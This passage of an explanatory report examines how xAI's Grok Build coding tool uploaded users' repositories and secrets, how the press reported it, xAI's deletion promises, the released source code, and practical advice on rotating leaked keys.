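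The Hacker News kept more of the caveats than most outlets. It reported that cereblab had not claimed xAI trained on the code, that staff had read it, or that ignored files were always included. It also explained that the planted passwords were fake, so the test had leaked nothing real. The Next Web listed "API keys" among the things the analysis had shown Grok Build sending, but its opening doesn't mention that the only key cereblab reported capturing was fake. Axios wrote more cautiously that the tool "appeared" to upload far more than necessary, "potentially" including sensitive information, but it misread the traffic figures when calculating its ratio of 26,000.

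Gergely reprinted cereblab's whole summary, including the line about training, and repeated the exaggeration in his headline, writing that xAI had uploaded every file it could find in the user's folder. He misspelled the researcher's name as "Cerblab" throughout.

Some people assumed that xAI would train Grok on the uploaded code. The blogger in Huxiu wrote that the upload had made everything of theirs part of a future Grok, and one highly rated comment on Slashdot joked that stealing the information was "just for training purposes". The suspicion is reasonable given xAI's policy on consumer data, but it is unproven, and no test from outside xAI could have proved it.

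The Register, as quoted on Slashdot, wrote that "researchers" had caught the tool, although the same passage names only cereblab. The Verge used the plural too, which makes one person's work sound like the agreed result of a group. It also wrote that Grok Build involved more "data retention" than similar tools, but cereblab compared only what each tool sent, not how long each company kept it.

The reports about SSH keys changed the most in retelling. CBINEWS reported one user's undocumented claim that Grok Build had uploaded an entire home directory, including SSH keys. ThreatCluster's timeline attributed the claim to "multiple users". By 22 July, Hyrax said that cereblab's traffic analysis had "proved" the upload of SSH keys, and put "SSH Key Theft" in its headline. Cereblab reports no SSH keys in any of its captures.

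CBINEWS made a mistake that favours xAI. It says that the rival tools Claude Code, Gemini and Codex open only single files but, read literally, the same sentence also says that they attach the Git history when they upload. The claim about Git history is the opposite of what cereblab found for Claude Code and Codex. It is most likely a translation or editing error, because the rest of the article treats the history as something Grok Build sent.

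Several headlines were less accurate than the articles below them. The blogger's headline says that Grok "stole" a whole codebase after being asked for a one-word reply, but according to the article, the codebase was fake and the blogger had to force the upload. Axios' headline says the company is "wiping" customer data, while the article's first sentence says only that the company will delete it. Hasırcıoğlu's headline says that Grok "is leaking" data and that Musk has admitted it. The uploads had stopped by then, and the promise to delete data as a precaution was not an admission of a leak.

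Some of the strong language in the coverage came from cereblab itself. Cereblab calls the recovered bundle "the smoking gun" and "airtight", and the address of its evidence collection includes "exfil", short for exfiltration, the security term for taking data out of a system without permission. The Stack likewise wrote that Grok Build had been "quietly exfiltrating" repositories. The word implies that users had not given permission, but whether they had is partly a dispute over xAI's privacy policy and default settings. The Stack was more cautious about the evidence, writing that the analysis was "suggesting" the uploads, though it didn't need to be for the two bundles that cereblab captured and cloned.

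### The entry in the OECD's incident monitor

The OECD's AI incident monitor has an entry on Grok Build, with an AI-generated summary and classification. A notice on the page warns against reporting the information as the official view of the OECD or its member countries. Readers could easily miss this and mistake the entry for the OECD's own finding.

The monitor distinguishes incidents from hazards, and the OECD entry classes Grok Build as an incident on the grounds that the harm had already happened. According to the entry, xAI violated users' privacy and intellectual property rights by uploading code and secrets without clear consent. Cereblab made no such legal claim, and the entry cites no court or regulator to support it. The classification is easier to defend than the legal claim, because people who had not knowingly agreed to hand over their source code had lost control of it, whether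 or not anyone at xAI looked at it.

The entry also attributes the incident partly to a "malfunction" of the AI system. This fits the evidence poorly, as does the entry's suggestion that the tool ignored an instruction. The entry lists the system's task as "content generation", which describes the model, not the upload code. Anyone using the database to count AI malfunctions would be including a data-collection feature that worked as designed.

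## xAI's response, the deletion promise and the released source code

xAI responded on X, in a few posts between Monday 13 July and Wednesday 15 July 2026. When The Hacker News covered the story on 14 July, the company had issued no security advisory and had put nothing about the uploads in its changelog.

### The posts of 13 to 15 July

In its first post, from the SpaceXAI account, xAI wrote that it never kept code or session traces from teams with zero data retention (ZDR), and that Grok Build also respected ZDR when people used it with an API key. It said everyone else could run `/privacy` to turn off retention and delete the data the client had already synced. In the press accounts of this post, xAI doesn't mention that it had already switched the uploads off. Subscribers could have concluded that their code was still going to xAI and that only the command would stop it.

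Musk went further the same day, according to Axios, writing that as a precaution everything users had uploaded to the company would be "completely and utterly deleted" and "Zero anything whatsoever will remain". Taken literally, this would include every photo and document people had ever given the Grok chatbot. xAI's later statement promised to delete only "coding data", which is probably what Musk meant.

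In another post, which Gergely quotes, Musk wrote that it was "helpful for debugging issues if we can retain some amount of data". He asked users to allow this and added that xAI always respected their privacy settings. Gergely found the post close to trolling, arguing that Git history and `.env` files are no use for debugging. That is a little too strong, because an engineer investigating a bad edit would want the project's files from before and after it, and the client did prepare such copies. Years of commit history would seldom help, though. Gergely himself guesses at the end of his article that a few engineers who wanted easier debugging caused the affair.

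On 15 July xAI released the source code with a longer statement, which Slashdot reproduces from The Register. xAI said that users had always been able to disable data upload in the client and that it had respected their choice. It acknowledged that during the early beta it had kept data by default from all users without zero data retention (ZDR), an admission that CyberInsider put in its headline. xAI said it had turned off default retention for all users "starting on July 12th" and was deleting the data it had kept.

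That date fits cereblab's retests, which found no storage requests on 13 July. But it is the date xAI gave for the end of default retention, and the retests measured what the client sent. xAI didn't say when it changed the upload flags.

### xAI's claims and the test results

xAI has a reasonable case on some points. It stopped the uploads within about a day of cereblab's report, promised deletion to people who had not asked for it, and published the client's code. Even Gergely, one of its harshest critics, credits the company with "some impressive execution" in the last 24 hours of the incident.

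xAI's claim that users could always disable uploading is true in a narrow sense. Wetlink's local switches worked in version 0.2.93, but few people would look for a way to turn off uploading they didn't know about. No published test covers earlier versions, so the "always" part of the claim relies on xAI's own statement.

Musk's broader claim, that xAI always respected privacy settings, is harder to defend. Grok Build uploaded cereblab's repository even though "Improve the model" was switched off. xAI can answer that this switch controls only training, but most people would call it a privacy setting and expect it to do more than that.

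No outsider has tested the claim about ZDR customers. Gergely asked, not very seriously, whether Grok Build had any enterprise customers at all.

xAI also said that it now offered "complete user privacy" and went beyond other major coding products. The first part can be true only for someone who runs the client with a model on their own hardware, an option xAI mentions. Anyone using xAI's model still sends it every file the agent opens. Turning retention off by default may well be stricter than some rivals' practice, but in cereblab's comparison Claude Code and Codex had sent no repository copies in the first place.

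### What would verify the deletion

Users can't look inside xAI's bucket, and even an empty bucket would not prove that every copy had been deleted. Staff may have copied files into other datasets or onto their own machines, and storage services often keep deleted files recoverable for a while. An outside auditor would need to see the bucket, its backups and its access logs. From the logs, the auditor should be able to identify who read or copied files before the deletion, and then trace those copies. If xAI had trained a model on the code, deleting the files would not remove what the model had learned from them.

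The Next Web reported that no independent audit had confirmed the deletion, and none appears to have followed. On 14 July, Cereblab described the deletion as "not yet confirmed complete" and has left that wording in the gist. xAI's statement is ambiguous, because xAI wrote "all retained data deleted" in one sentence and "we are deleting" the data in another. Amplifying, a site that profiles AI products, nevertheless lists the deletion as done.

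Deletion also has a drawback for users, because xAI may no longer be able to tell each of them which files it held. The best remaining record is then the client's log on the user's own disk, which shows what the client queued but not what arrived.

### The report of 143 surviving archives

One report suggests that the deletion was at least slow. According to Noqta's *xAI's Grok Build Caught Silently Uploading Entire Code Repositories to the Cloud* (15 July 2026), a user opted out with `/privacy`, queried xAI's storage service more than 24 hours later and found all 143 archives from their machine still there.

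Noqta doesn't name the user. It credits its article to The Hacker News, but that site's article on the uploads contains no such report, so the report's origin is unknown. Noqta also writes that cereblab would "re-check" the storage service daily and publish the results. This may mean that cereblab had already checked once and was the unnamed user, but the gist mentions no such check. Noqta is also careless elsewhere, saying that the uploads cereblab analysed included untracked files, which cereblab never showed.

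The check is technically plausible. In the 12-gigabyte session, the client sent one request to an address ending in `batch_exists`, apparently to find out which files the server already had. Someone who knew an archive's fingerprint could perhaps send the same kind of request. A positive reply would be fairly good evidence that xAI still had the archive, unless the server's index was outdated, but a negative reply would show only that this service could no longer find it.

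Even if the report is accurate, it doesn't show that Musk broke his promise, because he gave no deadline and a day is a short time to delete what may have been an enormous amount of data. It casts more doubt on xAI's claim that `/privacy` deletes previously synced data, because most users would expect that deletion to happen promptly. Repeating the check a month later would have been much more informative, but no result from such a check has surfaced.

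### Which keys to replace

A leaked key, like the passwords in the session archives, works until its owner cancels it, even if xAI deletes its copy. There is no confirmed case of anyone misusing a key from the bucket, but an owner can't rule it out, and replacing a key usually takes minutes.

The Hacker News advised former users not to wait for xAI and to replace any key in a file the agent had read, in a tracked file or in the Git history. The evidence from other users adds some less obvious places:

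| Where the key was | How it could have reached xAI | Replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| A file the agent opened, even an ignored one | Conversation and session archive | Yes |
| A tracked file | Repository copy | Yes |
| A deleted file still in the Git history | Repository copy | Yes |
| Claude Code's settings | Extra files, as in the blogger's forced run | Yes, as a precaution |
| The home directory, if someone started `grok` there | Copy of the whole folder, according to one user | Yes, including SSH keys |
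| An ignored file that was never committed or opened | Possibly the before-and-after archives | If misuse would be costly |

The order of the steps matters. Suppose the online shop's old payment key, `demo-4417`, is still in use, although the developer deleted it from the project long ago:

1. The developer creates a second key in the payment company's control panel.
2. The developer puts it in the shop's settings and makes a test purchase.
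3. The developer cancels `demo-4417`. Doing this first would have stopped the shop from taking payments.
4. The developer looks through the payment company's records for unfamiliar uses of the old key since the first Grok Build session.

To replace an SSH key, the owner creates a new pair and removes the old public key from every server that accepts it. xAI similarly advises its customers to disable or delete any key it issued that they suspect has leaked, and to create another.

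A developer who has forgotten which projects they opened can search the client's log for queued uploads, as wetlink did, and should do this before removing the program and its folder. Some of what a repository holds, such as a customer list or an unreleased product's source code, can't be replaced with a new version once uploaded.

### The released source code

xAI published Grok Build's source code on GitHub on 15 July under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, including commercially. Willison counted 844,530 lines of Rust, a programming language, leaving out blank lines and comments. Only about 3 per cent appeared to come directly from other projects. He presumed that xAI wanted to regain its users' trust.

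xAI released the code as a single commit, without its earlier history. That history would probably have shown when xAI's developers added the upload code and what notes they wrote about it.

Musk had said that xAI would release the code after a security review, and the release came roughly a day later. Gergely calls it rushed and quotes Elliot Arledge, an engineer who tried to run the project's automated tests with Cargo, Rust's standard build tool. The tests failed to compile, with more than 190 errors. After he fixed them, 24,663 tests passed and 28 failed. Arledge traced the errors to a difference between Cargo and Bazel, another build tool, which accepts what Cargo rejects. The errors were in the tests, so they don't show that the program was broken.

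Willison found that the code for sending files to a Google bucket was still there, in a file named `gcs.rs`, but seemed to be disabled. The function that had uploaded session archives now always returned an error. InfoQ's Chinese edition, in an article that Huxiu republished on 17 July, concluded that xAI could in theory turn the uploads back on without updating the client. This looks wrong for the session archives in the published code, because the function returns an error whatever a server-side flag is set to. xAI would have to distribute a new build to restore those uploads.

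InfoQ's conclusion does fit version 0.2.99, where The Hacker News reported that only the server's flag kept the upload code from running. Gergely credits Eklund with finding the code in later updates, so both may be describing the same analysis.

In an article dated 4 October, The Stochastic Parrot searched a version of the published code and found neither `disable_codebase_upload` nor the phrase "git bundle". The missing setting suggests that xAI had removed the repository upload as well, since the setting would have no other use. The missing phrase is weaker evidence, because programmers normally write a command and its arguments as separate pieces of text, so code that makes a Git bundle need not contain the two words side by side.

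### Why the source doesn't settle what the program does

Most users install a program that xAI has already compiled, and compiled code is very hard to compare with its source by reading. According to the project's README, xAI periodically updates the public code from an internal repository. The compiled program could therefore differ from the public code, either on purpose or because the public copy is out of date.

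The usual way to check that released source code matches a distributed program is a reproducible build. xAI would publish the exact tools and settings it uses, and outsiders would compile the source the same way and compare the fingerprint of their build with that of xAI's program. A match would show that xAI's program was built from the released source. No one appears to have produced a match for Grok Build, and Arledge's trouble with the tests suggests that outsiders would find it difficult.

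Musk promised that xAI's parent company would release all of the code for X, his social network, and invite outside reviewers to confirm that it matched the running system. He is not reported to have made the same offer for Grok Build.

A developer can avoid the problem by compiling and running the published code. A commenter on cereblab's gist advertised a community version called Gork Build that supposedly sends no secrets to xAI. But the client's source doesn't include what xAI does with data after receiving it, so it can't be used to verify the deletion.

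### Trace uploads after July

The client could still upload session traces in September. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 1.0.20* (2026), which covers a release of 4 September, describes a setting called `wait_for_uploads`, off by default. When it is on, Grok Build finishes uploading each turn's trace before it returns its answer. At the end of a headless run, the client now allows at least about 150 seconds for unfinished uploads.

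This doesn't necessarily contradict the July promises. xAI's customer page, last updated on 10 October, describes a screen that asks users to let the company keep data "to improve the product and model". The client might upload traces only for users who agree. The release notes don't specify whether uploads are limited in this way or whether a trace includes file contents. Someone could find out by refusing permission on that screen and intercepting the client's traffic, as cereblab did in July.

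Releasebot's *Grok Build Updates & Release Notes* (2026) collects xAI's notes for versions 1.0.62 to 1.0.77, released between 16 October and 5 November. The notes mention neither repository uploads nor trace uploads. Version 1.0.65 changed one privacy control so that setting `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` to any value turns telemetry off, even `0` or `false`, which could otherwise mean "don't disable it". It isn't clear whether this also stops trace uploads.

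Release notes don't reliably show this kind of change. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 0.2.28* (2026) lists the 13 June release as having no user-facing changes, although that release added a variable named `GROK_WORKSPACE_UPLOAD_QUEUE_ENABLED`.

### Legal consequences

No lawsuit or regulatory action over the uploads had become public by early December 2026. Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, X and the renamed xAI on 23 November, but over sexual images people made with Grok, as The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reported. The OECD's database entry on Grok Build has no legal force.

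The commenter who blamed Grok Build for leaked keys and a broken MacBook also offered to pay for help preparing evidence for court. Such a case could be hard to prove, because the claimant would have to show what xAI received and the company has promised to delete the best evidence of it.

### What xAI has not explained

The Hacker News and Axios both listed questions that xAI had left open in July. Its later statement and its October customer page answer hardly any of them:

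- **Why the client took whole repositories.** Musk's remark about debugging is the nearest thing to a reason, and it refers only to "some amount of data".
- **How long this went on.** Grok Build's public beta began on 14 May, so ordinary users' code could have been going to xAI for up to about 60 days. The variable added on 13 June hints that part of the upload system may have been newer than that. xAI has also not said how long it kept each archive.
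- **How many people it affected.** xAI could presumably have counted the accounts with files in the bucket before deleting anything.
- **Whether anyone looked at the code.** The bucket's access logs might show this, if xAI kept any.
- **Whether xAI trained a model on it.** The company has promised to delete the files but has not said what it used them for while it had them.
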